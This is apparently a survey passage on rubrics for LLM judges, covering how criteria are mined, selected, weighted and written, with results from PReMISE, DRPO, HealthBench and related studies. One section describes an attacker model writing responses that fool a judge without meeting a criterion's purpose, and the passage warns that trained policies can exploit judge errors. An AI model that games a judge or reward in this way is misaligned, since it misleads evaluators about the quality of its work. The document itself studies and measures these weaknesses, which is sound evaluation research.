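Tasks have changed more. Many current benchmarks have criteria that a judge could not guess from a short label, as it can with "fluency". In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each case. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the style with a criterion that requires the response to name a standard second-line type of drug and the right initial dose for a patient whose blood pressure has stayed high. A judge could not infer either requirement from the label "medical accuracy". The 2025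 result is therefore a reason to keep descriptions of familiar qualities short, but it has little bearing on criteria that supply facts or requirements.

More detailed instructions also tend to keep a judge's scores steadier when someone rewords the prompt, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). A correlation with human scores may miss this benefit. Steadier scores make comparisons easier to repeat, but they are not necessarily closer to the truth.

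### When judges agree with one another but not with people

Developers often use several judges and treat disagreement as a sign that a criterion is ambiguous. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether fixing the ambiguity improves the scores. They broke the rubrics of three datasets into 75 small criteria and had five judges from three companies apply them to a development set. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, and it rewrote the criteria that the judges had disagreed on most often. The procedure also attached examples of clear passes and failures where it could find them. The method is cheap because no step used human scores.

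Almost any rewriting might help a little, so as a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the targeted edits increased agreement between judges, as intended. Han and Kim measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha rose by 0.069 from 0.577. The targeted version also beat the control by 0.074, so the choice of criteria mattered.

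Agreement with human experts did not improve. The rank correlation between the judges' scores and the experts' changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and on a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count under the rules Han and Kim set beforehand. On all three datasets, scores from the randomly edited rubric were slightly closer to people's scores than those from the targeted one, though each difference could be due to chance.

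Suppose judges must score whether a summary covers the important points, and they disagree about which points are important. An editor, without consulting an expert, changes the criterion to whether the summary "mentions the people and figures in the opening paragraph". The judges now agree easily, but an expert who cares most about the consequences of the event may disagree with all of them.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets out two conditions for a valid judge. The judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit to the response doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit alters that quality. A judge that passes every response meets the first condition but is useless because it fails the second.

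Even agreement with human labels can come from shallow cues. A predictor given only the surface form of responses reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. On MT-Bench, it matched 67.4% of human votes. A judge with a similar score might be using the same cues instead of evaluating the content of the responses.

### When the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict

Bagaria and colleagues looked for another kind of shortcut by training a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the response. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the criteria came from HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a test of research assistants. The classifier scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, even after adjusting for one verdict being more common than the other. The text of a criterion therefore partly predicted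 whether the judge would mark it as met.

A classifier could predict the judge's scores even if the judge read every response with care, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. "Gives the exact starting dose" is harder than "replies in the user's language", and a classifier can learn which sorts of criteria responses tend to miss.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests in which difficulty was less of a problem. In one, they kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and gave the judge two responses, one written to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict should have flipped for every pair, but it flipped in the expected direction for only 37.7% of the 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for responses by Gemma and 32.2% for responses by Llama.

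These failures are more worrying than the classifier's success, because the judge's verdict stayed the same after the evidence or the standard had changed. Some may come from faulty test material. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the paired responses and the reversed criteria, and the human checks may have missed mistakes. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

The results also depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by late 2026, and the reversal tests did not include a leading model, so their rates shouldn't be applied to a model like Claude Opus 5.5. But a developer can easily repeat the test by writing a few responses that clearly meet a criterion and a few that clearly don't, then checking whether the verdict changes.

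### PReMISE: criteria mined from preferences

If clearer wording and agreement among judges are not enough, a rubric needs outside evidence about what people value. One source is preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Roy and colleagues describe two existing methods, both from 2025, that turn such pairs into criteria. Inverse Constitutional AI compresses the preferences into a few written principles. Auto-Rubric starts from a few pairs and builds a more detailed, layered rubric.

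PReMISE, by Roy and colleagues at Amazon, mines criteria in a similar way and then tests and repairs them. The aim is a set that applies to many prompts. The mining has three steps:

1. A model reads 1,000 pairs and, for each, names between 5 and 15 criteria on which the two responses differ.
2. The program groups similar criteria, and a model merges those that measure the same thing. It should merge two only if no response could score high on one and low on the other.
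3. The program discards criteria with little support in the data and picks about 20 that are common but different from one another.

On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, merging reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711. Of these, 40 had enough support, and 20 were included in the final list. A typical criterion from another dataset requires the answer to appear in the first complete sentence.

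Roy and colleagues put the mined rubrics and five kinds of existing rubric through four tests.

Three judges rate how well-formed each criterion is by checking whether it covers a single behaviour, contains no contradictions, describes something observable in the response, is concrete enough to apply, and has clear limits. The score is the average number of checks passed, out of five.

A reliability test checks whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdict when run again, and whether scores stay stable when the wording changes.

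A rubric fits preferences if a judge using it picks the preferred response in new pairs. Roy and colleagues also count how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how many separate dimensions the scores contain. On UltraFeedback, the 20 mined criteria behaved like about 15 independent ones, so most of them carried separate information.

**Resistance to exploitation.** An attacking model sees a criterion and writes 500 responses meant to score well on it while violating its purpose. For a criterion about evidence, it might use citations and technical terms without any real support. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, and 7 or more counts as high. Another model, the verifier, then decides whether a high-scoring response is a real exploit, without seeing the judge's score. The exploit rate, which Roy and colleagues call the Verified Fool Rate, is

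$$\text{exploit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i v_i$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *h* is 1 if the judge gave a high score, and *v* is 1 if the verifier found an exploit. An attempt counts only if both are 1.

The table shows the main results before any repairs, averaged over the datasets. AutoRule derives its criteria from a model's reasoning about preferences, CritiQ from human judgements of data quality, and AgentEval from a description of the task.

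| Rubric source | Average number of criteria | Well-formedness (of 5) | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Exploit rate | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
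| PReMISE, as mined | 20.0 | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |

No source led on all four tests. High agreement between judges also didn't protect against exploits. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, judges using the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI had an agreement alpha of 0.805, yet 68.7% of the attacks succeeded. Either the same responses fooled all the judges, or the judges agreed on ordinary responses but one of them was easily fooled by hostile ones.

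A low exploit rate can also be misleading. Auto-Rubric's criteria are so narrow that on UltraFeedback an average of only 3% applied to any given prompt, which leaves an attacker few criteria to exploit. With a vague criterion like "helpfulness", a clear violation is hard to find because so many responses could count as helpful. Roy and colleagues argue that specific criteria look more exploitable partly because they set a definite requirement that an attacker can pretend to meet.

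### What the repairs achieved

The mined rubric had the lowest accuracy in the table because the mining step looked for criteria on which responses differ, even though those differences don't always make a response better. Many pairs differ in length, for instance, but the longer response may be preferred only half the time. The first fix is to score both responses in each pair and keep a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it.

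The other repair rewrites criteria that attackers have exploited. A model receives examples of the judge's mistakes and chooses from seven kinds of edit, such as capping the score of a response with a fatal flaw. "Response is well-structured and organized" might gain an instruction not to reward bullet points or headings that add no meaning. The program accepts a new wording only if, on examples set aside for testing, it lowers the exploit rate without reducing reliability by more than a fixed amount.

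| Version of the PReMISE rubric | Accuracy on preferences | Exploit rate | Agreement among judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As mined | 65.0% | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Criteria selected by preference | 68.6% | 43.2% | 0.499 |
| Criteria reworded against exploits, with a limit on lost reliability | 64.9% | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Criteria reworded against exploits, without that limit | 64.8% | 29.9% | 0.488 |

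The two main gains came from different rubrics. Selecting criteria raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% but left the exploit rate fairly high. Rewording them cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no change in agreement, but did not improve accuracy. When Roy and colleagues combined the two changes, the exploit rate averaged about 38% and alpha about 0.47.

The mined rubric made the judges less accurate, and repairing it only brought them back to about the accuracy they had with no rubric. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats. In one of the six combinations, the judge often did not answer in the required format without a rubric, so its score there is meaningless. Across the other five, average accuracy was 68.7% with no rubric, 65.1% with the mined rubric and 68.5% with the repaired one.

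Most of the improvement also came from one dataset, UltraFeedback, with accuracy rising by an average of about 10.5 points there and 1.4 points on the other three. A language model produced UltraFeedback's labels, so the largest gain was in predicting another model's preferences rather than people's.

The drop in exploits is more substantial, because it changes which faults a response can have and still score well. But the measured drop depends on how accurately the verifier recognises exploits. Roy and colleagues compared its decisions on 42 responses with the majority view of three people. The verifier called 22 of the responses exploits, and the majority agreed on 16. It missed three that the majority considered exploits. Some of the exploits counted in the 46.4% and 36.0% figures are therefore probably false alarms, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

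Even after rewording, about 30% to 36% of the deliberate attempts still counted as exploits, depending on the version. That rate may be tolerable when the responses come from a model that has never seen the rubric, but it is a greater concern when the score is a training reward, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Roy and colleagues left using the scores as rewards to future work.

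## What changes when the judge picks the criteria for each question?

A fixed rubric often includes criteria that hardly matter for the question, such as creativity in a reply about a blocked drain. One remedy is to have a model choose the relevant criteria from a list for each question, as Ye and colleagues did with FLASK's twelve skills. Singla and colleagues then used criteria chosen this way to improve a model's answers, in a method called Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization (DRPO).

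### How the choice can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a user asks what is in today's news. The model has no search tool, and its knowledge stops a year ago. One possible response is a lively bulletin that presents last year's events as today's. Another admits that the model can't see today's news and suggests where to look. A judge might score them like this:

| | False bulletin | Honest reply |
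|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Factuality | 2 | 5 |
| Depth | 4 | 2 |
| Engagement | 5 | 3 |
| Admitting limitations | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of the first five | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Mean of factuality and limitations | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Mean of clarity and engagement | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A fixed list of the first five aspects puts the false bulletin ahead, because its four high scores outweigh its poor score for factuality. Adding limitations as a sixth aspect puts the honest reply narrowly ahead, at 3.83 to 3.67. If the judge selects only factuality and limitations, the honest reply leads by 3.5 points. Limitations is also easier to score, because a judge without a search tool may not have today's news either, but it can detect that the bulletin doesn't mention the model's cut-off date.

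Letting the judge choose the criteria can also hide the fault completely. If the judge selects clarity and engagement, the false bulletin gets a perfect score, which doesn't show that its facts were wrong. The fixed list would at least record the 2 for factuality.

What the judge has read before it chooses the criteria therefore matters. A judge that had already read the bulletin and rated it highly could, without intent to deceive, favour criteria on which the bulletin does well.

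### How DRPO works

DRPO rewrites the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, and a set of sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also does the rewriting.

1. The judge reads a question and writes a short analysis of its topic, the user's aim, any ambiguities, the best form for an answer and the likely difficulties. It then selects between two and five aspects and explains why. The menu has 14: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement, conciseness, safety, compliance with instructions, limitations, critical thinking, creativity, interactivity, empathy and cultural sensitivity. The judge can also propose aspects that aren't on the menu.
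2. The judge reads a response and scores it from 1 to 5 on each selected aspect, with a brief reason for each score.
3. The editor improves the sample answers. There are 16 samples, half of them ordinary questions and half harmful requests. The judge scores each answer on the aspects selected for its question, and the editor revises it in response to the comments, five times over.
4. The editor improves the system prompt. In each of 20 rounds, the program takes one question from a pool of 180 and adds the two most similar samples. The model answers under each current system prompt, the judge scores and comments on the answers, and the editor writes three revisions of each prompt. The program keeps the best two for the next round.

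Beam search keeps a few promising candidates at each step instead of only one. The search for one model's system prompt produces about 120 candidates.

The reward in the second step is the plain mean over the selected aspects:

$$R(\text{response}) = \frac{1}{|C_q|}\sum_{c \in C_q} s_c(\text{response})$$

Here $C_q$ is the set of aspects selected for question *q*, $|C_q|$ is the number of them, and $s_c$ is the score on aspect *c*. The selected aspects have equal weight, and any aspect the judge leaves out has zero weight.

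Two features of this procedure limit the danger in the news example. The judge selects the aspects from the question alone, before it sees any response, so the model can't influence the criteria by writing in a certain way. The program then stores the selection and reuses it, so competing prompts are scored on the same questions and aspects, and their scores are comparable. A mean of 4.5 for empathy and clarity on one question would otherwise be hard to compare with a mean of 4.5 for factuality and depth on another.

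But each round uses only one question, so a system prompt can do well because it happens to suit that question. The editor, a language model, is instructed to produce a prompt that works for all kinds of questions, but giving that instruction doesn't test whether the prompt does.

### Criteria for the question, a prompt for the model

In DRPO, the aspects depend on the question but not on the model, because the program reuses the stored selections for every model it tunes. The finished system prompt depends on the model whose answers the judge criticised, and it stays the same for every question that users ask later.

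The prompt for Mistral-7b includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary repetition, a common problem in small base models. The prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo includes instructions to avoid technical jargon and not to overwhelm the user with information. Singla and colleagues see these differences as evidence that the search found each model's weaknesses.

That is plausible for repetition and jargon, but other parts of the prompts have simpler explanations. Both prompts include a statement that the model has no access to real-time data. The editor was instructed to list such limits, so the search didn't have to discover them. It was also instructed to include tips on not sounding like a robot. GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt includes advice to discuss authorial intent and historical context, which seems more likely to be left over from a few questions about books or history than to address a weakness of the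 model.

Singla and colleagues used a transfer test to measure how much a model benefits from a system prompt optimised for it. They tested two base models, giving each model its own optimised prompt, the prompt optimised for the other model, and a basic prompt. The scores are averages over the five ordinary aspects of the six-aspect test.

| Model | Own prompt | Other model's prompt | Basic prompt |
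|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 4.06 | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.23 | 4.19 | 4.17 |

Each model scored highest with its own prompt, but the margin was at most 0.06. Mistral-7b scored slightly lower with Llama's prompt than with the basic one. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained more from its system prompt, which raised its score from 4.42 to 4.55.

The sample answers made a larger difference. Without them, Llama-2-70b's score fell from 4.23 to 3.63 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 4.55 to 4.34. These answers are the same for every model, so they contributed more than the part of DRPO that is fitted to each model's weaknesses.

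### Did choosing the criteria improve the answers?

The base version of Mistral-7b scored 4.06 with DRPO and 3.56 with the hand-written URIAL prompt, while the trained version scored 3.66 with a basic prompt. These scores can't show whether choosing the criteria helped, because DRPO also searched through many more prompts and sample answers than were tried for URIAL.

In one experiment on the trained version of Mistral-7b, Singla and colleagues varied only the choice of criteria. The full method scored 4.06. The score was 4.02 when the judge used a fixed list for the system prompt but still selected aspects for the sample answers, and 3.86 when it used a fixed list for the sample answers.

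The fixed list covered the same six aspects as the final test: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Singla and colleagues chose it to give the baseline the best chance, but criteria selected for each question still did better. This suggests that targeting the tested qualities directly is not always the best way to improve them. However, the reported average leaves out safety, so the baseline had less of an advantage than it seems.

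A difference of 0.04 is too small to mean much. Replacing beam search with either of two simpler searches also lowered the score to 4.02. The drop to 3.86 is larger, but it comes from one model and one set of 16 rewritten samples.

It also has more than one possible cause. The selecting judge could choose from 14 aspects, while the fixed judge had six. The selecting judge also used at most five at a time, which may have given the editor clearer advice. Singla and colleagues don't report a run with all 14 aspects on every question, which would have shown how much the longer list contributes, or a run with aspects drawn at random, which would have shown whether the judge chose better than chance.

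The final scores came from another version of GPT-4 Turbo, closely related to the judge and editor that shaped the prompts, so part of the gain may reflect preferences these models share. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose by 0.41 over a basic prompt, and depth and engagement account for nearly nine tenths of the rise. Engagement rose from 3.55 to 4.58, while factuality rose from 4.41 to 4.53. The editor's instructions called for engaging, human-like answers, so engagement would probably have risen substantially whichever aspects the judge selected.

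The test was also poorly suited to showing the main benefit of choosing criteria for each question, because it had no scores for conciseness, empathy or admitting limitations. If DRPO had taught a model to stop inventing today's news, the improvement would have appeared only indirectly, in the factuality or helpfulness scores, and a reply admitting that the model didn't know the news might have lost marks for depth.

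### A longer menu, tested on other people's criteria

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, avoids that last problem. It groups similar physician-written criteria from HealthBench and condenses them into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. For each new prompt, a judge rates the relevance of all 29 on a five-point scale and keeps those with high ratings. For example, the judge keeps a criterion about the format of clinical notes when the user wants a clinical note, but not when the user wants a diagnosis.

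The selected criteria go into the prompt as advice, and in reinforcement learning they also determine the reward. A response scores 1 for each good criterion it meets and −1 for each fault it shows, and the reward is the mean over the selected criteria.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on the physicians' original criteria rather than these 29, with GPT-4.1 as judge and conversations that were not part of training. The table compares all 29 criteria with a selection of them on HealthBench tasks that involve health data. The highest possible score is 1.

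| Model | All 29 criteria | Selected criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.051 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.279 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.328 | 0.445 |
| o3 | 0.391 | 0.509 |
| GPT-5 | 0.486 | 0.597 |

Selecting criteria for each question also gave better results for all five models on a harder part of HealthBench and on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test with its own criteria. The gains across all three tests ranged from 0.03 to 0.29. The CSEDB gains, from 0.08 to 0.17, are the most convincing because the 29 criteria came from HealthBench and might be expected to suit HealthBench questions.

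This is much stronger evidence for selection than DRPO's experiment, but it mostly concerns criteria given to a model as advice. Yang and colleagues only put the criteria in the prompt for GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, without training them, so those rows show that a short, relevant checklist helps a model more than a long one with irrelevant items. The two Qwen models could receive the criteria both as advice and as a reward, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. These results don't show whether a judge scores responses more accurately with selected criteria.

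Yang and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially, for instance with stock phrases or excessive disclaimers. A criterion that rewards admitting limitations carries this risk, because a model that appends "my knowledge may be out of date" to every answer would score well without helping users tell which answers to doubt.

### How well does a judge choose?

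In Ye and colleagues' check of 200 sampled prompts, people approved 95% of GPT-4's choices of skills. GPT-4 saw a reference answer when it chose, but DRPO's judge doesn't see one. Approving a reasonable-looking choice is also easier than making one. In Yang and colleagues' study, the judge's selections matched the human rubrics 83% of the time.

With GPT-4 as the judge, scores on the selected FLASK skills also correlated better with human scores than one overall score did (0.680 against 0.641). But this comparison doesn't test whether scoring three chosen skills works better than scoring all twelve.

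The most direct check of a judge's choice of criteria comes from research on safety. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose five safety rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of responses. Llama-3-70B scored both responses on those rules, and they treated the response with the higher mean score as the preferred one. They trained a reward model, which gives a response a single score, on about 1,000 such pairs and tested how often it favoured the right response on a safety benchmark of 740 pairs.

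| How the rules were chosen | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks the five most important for each pair | 92.8 |
| The same five random rules for every pair | 92.9 |
| Five new random rules for each pair | 93.3 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 |
| A trained selector picks five for each pair | 95.1 |

GPT-4's selection did no better than random selection, and barely better than the reward model before this training, which scored 92.7. The first three results differ by about four pairs out of 740, so they are effectively equal. This raises doubts about DRPO, which also relies on a GPT-4 model to choose the criteria. But choosing five of 100 overlapping safety rules is harder than choosing from 14 distinct aspects, and GPT-4 may have picked sensible rules on which both responses did equally well.

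Li and colleagues' own selector addresses that second difficulty. They trained it to find the five rules with the largest total of

$$|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)| + \gamma \cdot \text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

where $\psi_i(A)$ and $\psi_i(B)$ are the scores of the two responses on rule *i*. The second term measures how similar the wording of the rule $u_i$ is to the prompt *x*, and γ sets how much that similarity counts. If both responses respect the user's privacy, a privacy rule can't help to choose between them, however important privacy is. The relevance term keeps out rules that separate the responses but have nothing to do with the prompt, such as a rule on sexual harassment for a question about putting out a fire.

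Li and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, picking the criteria on which the two responses differ most gives the most information about which response is truly better. In practice, a large difference can also come from a mistake by the judge, and the method will then favor the criterion the judge scored wrongly. The method also needs both responses before it can choose, so the criteria depend on what the models wrote. Swapping the two responses wouldn't change the selection, so neither has a built-in advantage.

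The trained selector's lead over all 100 rules comes almost entirely from a stronger preference for refusals. It was right on about 13 more of the 136 pairs in one set of questions that a model should refuse, but wrong on about six more of the 250 pairs in which a harmless question contains an alarming word. A developer who already gets complaints about needless refusals might prefer the reward model with the lower score.

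Choosing criteria is even harder when there are more candidates. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model produce a large pool of possible criteria for each of four legal review tasks. On average, the pool contained 87.6% of the criteria that senior experts had written. The 60 highest-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%, although a program with access to the experts' list could cover the full 87.6% with 60 or fewer.

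The ranking used text similarity, not a judge, and favoured candidates that resembled many others in the pool. A requirement that appeared in ten versions therefore ranked above an important one that appeared once. A judge might well do better, but adding criteria to a menu helps only if the selector can find the important ones.

### Weights instead of a yes-or-no choice

Selection is abrupt, since an aspect either counts fully or not at all. A softer method keeps every aspect and changes its weight from prompt to prompt. A well-known early example is the reward model ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It gives a response 19 separate scores, as *reward-lens* (2026) explains, while a small network called a gate reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that add up to one. *Mecellem Models* (2026) applies the same idea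 to Turkish legal text with five qualities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i(\text{prompt}) \cdot r_i(\text{response})$$

Each α is a weight and each *r* is a score for one quality. The gate learns its weights from pairs of responses in which the preferred one is known. It can give more weight to accuracy about statutes when the question concerns regulations, and to the quality of case citations when the question concerns precedent. DRPO's formula is the special case in which the selected aspects share the weight equally and the others get zero.

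In the news example, a gate might give 0.4 each to factuality and limitations and 0.05 to each of the other four aspects. The false bulletin would score 2.15 and the honest reply 4.65. The margin is smaller than under strict selection, but a mistake by the gate would also do less harm because every aspect still affects the score. However, no single set of weights describes how such a model scores responses, because the gate's weights change with the prompt. For analyses that cover all 19 scores together, *reward-lens* uses their plain average as an approximation.

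*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a simpler method that is partly fixed and partly adaptive. The judge always receives the same general qualities, plus one sentence specific to the prompt's category. For mathematics, that sentence directs attention to valid reasoning, correct steps and the right final answer. The researchers fixed these sentences before collecting any results, so they couldn't choose wording that favoured a particular method. This method adapts much less than DRPO because every prompt in a category gets the same sentence. For example, questions about today's news and ancient Rome might both fall under factuality, though only the first needs a warning about outdated knowledge.

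Some judges choose the criteria while they compare responses. When Roy and colleagues tested how well rubrics predict preferences, they told the judge that not every dimension applies and that it should weigh the ones that matter. The judge returned only a verdict, so nobody can check which dimensions it used. *SESSE* (2026) makes the choice visible. The judge first selects the relevant groups of criteria, then answers a question about each criterion with A, B or "not applicable", which doesn't count as a vote. In the second step, the judge can still exclude an irrelevant criterion, such as one about code when the request is for a poem, but it can't restore a group that it wrongly skipped in the first.

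## Who writes the criteria for a single task, and how good are they?

Selecting criteria from a menu works only if the menu contains the right ones for the question. Hardly any menu would include criteria for judging advice to someone giving birth at a clinic with no surgeon, so an expert or a model has to write them for that question.

### What physicians wrote for HealthBench

For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, 262 physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations between users and a chatbot. The criteria describe what the next reply should and shouldn't contain, and each is worth a set number of points. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reprints the 14 criteria for a user who is in labour at a small rural health post and asks what to do if there are complications. A reply earns 10 points for saying that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer to the nearest centre that can handle the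 case, and loses 10 for recommending manoeuvres, such as rotating the baby's shoulders, that people in labour can't perform on themselves. Someone who had only listed the treatments for a stuck shoulder might have rewarded that advice.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 summaries. The lists ranged from 2 to 48 criteria, with a median of 12. About 30% of the criteria described something to avoid. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria for individual conversations. The rest were consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, and one of these concerns referring emergencies to care.

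Physicians graded model responses against HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, so researchers can measure how often physicians agree. HealthBench's developers report agreement of 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement in the other 77.5% could arise by chance, because 77% of verdicts were "met", and two people who answered at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

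Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer questions might therefore help, but only a little, because these problems accounted for about 3% of the variation. All these verdicts concern the consensus criteria, so physicians might agree more or less often on criteria written for one conversation.

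### Writing from the prompt alone

Experts are expensive, and a developer may need criteria for 100,000 prompts. The cheapest alternative is to show a model the prompt and ask for a list of criteria. Dhole did this for the labour question with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, which wrote ten criteria, including one about immediate transfer to a hospital that can operate. Most were sensible but general. The physicians' list mentioned working with the clinic's staff while waiting for transport, but the model's list did not.

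The list also has the same sign error as Gunjal and colleagues' chemistry rubric. Five of the list's criteria describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency, but carry negative points. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so a judge that applied the list literally would give 0 to a reply that did everything right.

This fault may be common. On 300 HealthBench questions, physicians' own answers averaged 0.37 on the physicians' criteria and −0.04 on the criteria that Qwen3-14B wrote from the prompt alone. Dhole doesn't explain the negative average, but reversed signs would produce one.

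### Learning from experts' lists for similar questions

Dhole's method, RubricRAG, finds 20 similar questions in a collection and shows the model the physicians' criteria for them. The criteria the model then wrote for the labour question are more specific, and only one of the five penalties has the wrong sign.

Across questions, the model missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of its own criteria resembled none of the physicians', down from 56%. But the lists became more repetitive. In the labour example, one criterion rewards urging a transfer and another penalises failing to urge it, so the same advice counts twice.

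Retrieval accounts for only part of the improvement in scores. Dhole measured the correlation between scores from model-written criteria and scores from physicians' criteria. It was 0.426 with the prompt alone, 0.466 with randomly chosen examples, and 0.495 with similar examples retrieved for the prompt. Turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it further, to 0.545, a larger gain than that from using similar examples instead of random ones. The method also needs a stock of expert criteria in the same field, which many fields don't have.

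### Building criteria from reference answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced criteria for about 110,000 prompts without experts. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A model reads the prompt, a reference answer and some principles of good rubric design, such as testing one thing per criterion. It then writes a list.
2. Several models write lists in this way, and a model merges them, removing repetition and resolving conflicts.
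3. A model reads two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. For example, a question about whether code is correct might become a question about whether it handles an unusual input efficiently.

The third stage addresses the problem that scores don't distinguish the best answer if every good answer meets every criterion. The final lists average more than 30 criteria for medicine and writing, and even the large model Qwen3-235B scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on them.

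To see what each stage contributed, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on criteria from each version and tested it on HealthBench. The score was 60.9 out of 100 when GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria directly, 63.8 after the first stage, 65.0 after merging and 66.2 after the third stage. The first stage added the reference answer and the principles together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

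Another comparison used the same medical questions as Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only the criteria. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The quality of the criteria mattered for that score, although a higher HealthBench score can partly reflect longer answers that cover more items.

### Writing criteria from the differences between two answers

A judge that compares two responses needs only the criteria on which they differ, as with the safety rules chosen for each pair. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model read both responses, list the important differences, and write weighted criteria about them. They also give the model general written guidelines on what kinds of criteria to prefer. The judge then scores each criterion from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (it is much better). A program takes the usual weighted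 average of the scores, and the first response wins if the result is positive.

Jia and colleagues tested how much a model's criteria improve when it first sees the responses. On RewardBench v2, a test of whether judges pick the better response, accuracy was 86.2% when the model wrote criteria from the prompt alone, 88.9% when it saw both responses, and 90.7% when it also listed their differences before writing. On a set of Chinese preferences, the three figures were 75.5%, 80.6% and 82.3%.

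Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, also start from two responses, but they tell the model that writes the criteria which one people preferred. This large model analyses each response, quoting the relevant passages, and then writes a few criteria that explain the preference. Liu and colleagues discard any list of criteria that doesn't lead a judge to the same preference. They used 3,000 such examples to train a smaller model to write criteria for new pairs. The smaller model is given the responses but not the preference.

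With this writer, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% across three tests. It averaged 76.4% with no criteria and 79.0% with a writer trained on criteria that the large model produced without first analysing the responses.

### What seeing the answers can do to the criteria

| Source of criteria | What the writer sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | The request | Criteria are generic or miss unstated needs |
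| RubricRAG | The request and experts' criteria for similar requests | Criteria repeat one another or fit the earlier requests better |
| RubricHub | The request, a reference answer and later two strong answers | Incidental features of those answers become requirements |
| Open Rubric System | The request and both responses | Criteria overlook faults that both responses share |
| CDRRM, when preparing training data | The request, both responses and the known preference | Criteria justify the preference after the fact |

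The risk in the last row is hindsight bias. Suppose people preferred the shorter of two travel plans because the longer one recommended a closed museum. A model given the preference, but no information about the closure, may write a criterion that travel plans should be short. The consistency check would keep that criterion because it matches the preference for this pair.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how the responses can shape the criteria even when the writer doesn't know which response was preferred. A user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. One response was a short paragraph, and the other was a long report with headings that broke off mid-sentence. The trained writer wrote two rules, that the summary must be complete and that it must not include headings or bullet points the user didn't request. The first rule would make sense for any summary. The second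 was probably based partly on the report, because many executive summaries have headings and the user hadn't ruled them out.

The accuracy figures don't show whether such criteria are sound. They measure whether the judge picks the preferred response, and a criterion can lead the judge to that response for a poor reason. Someone who writes the criteria before seeing any answers avoids this problem but can't know which distinctions will matter.

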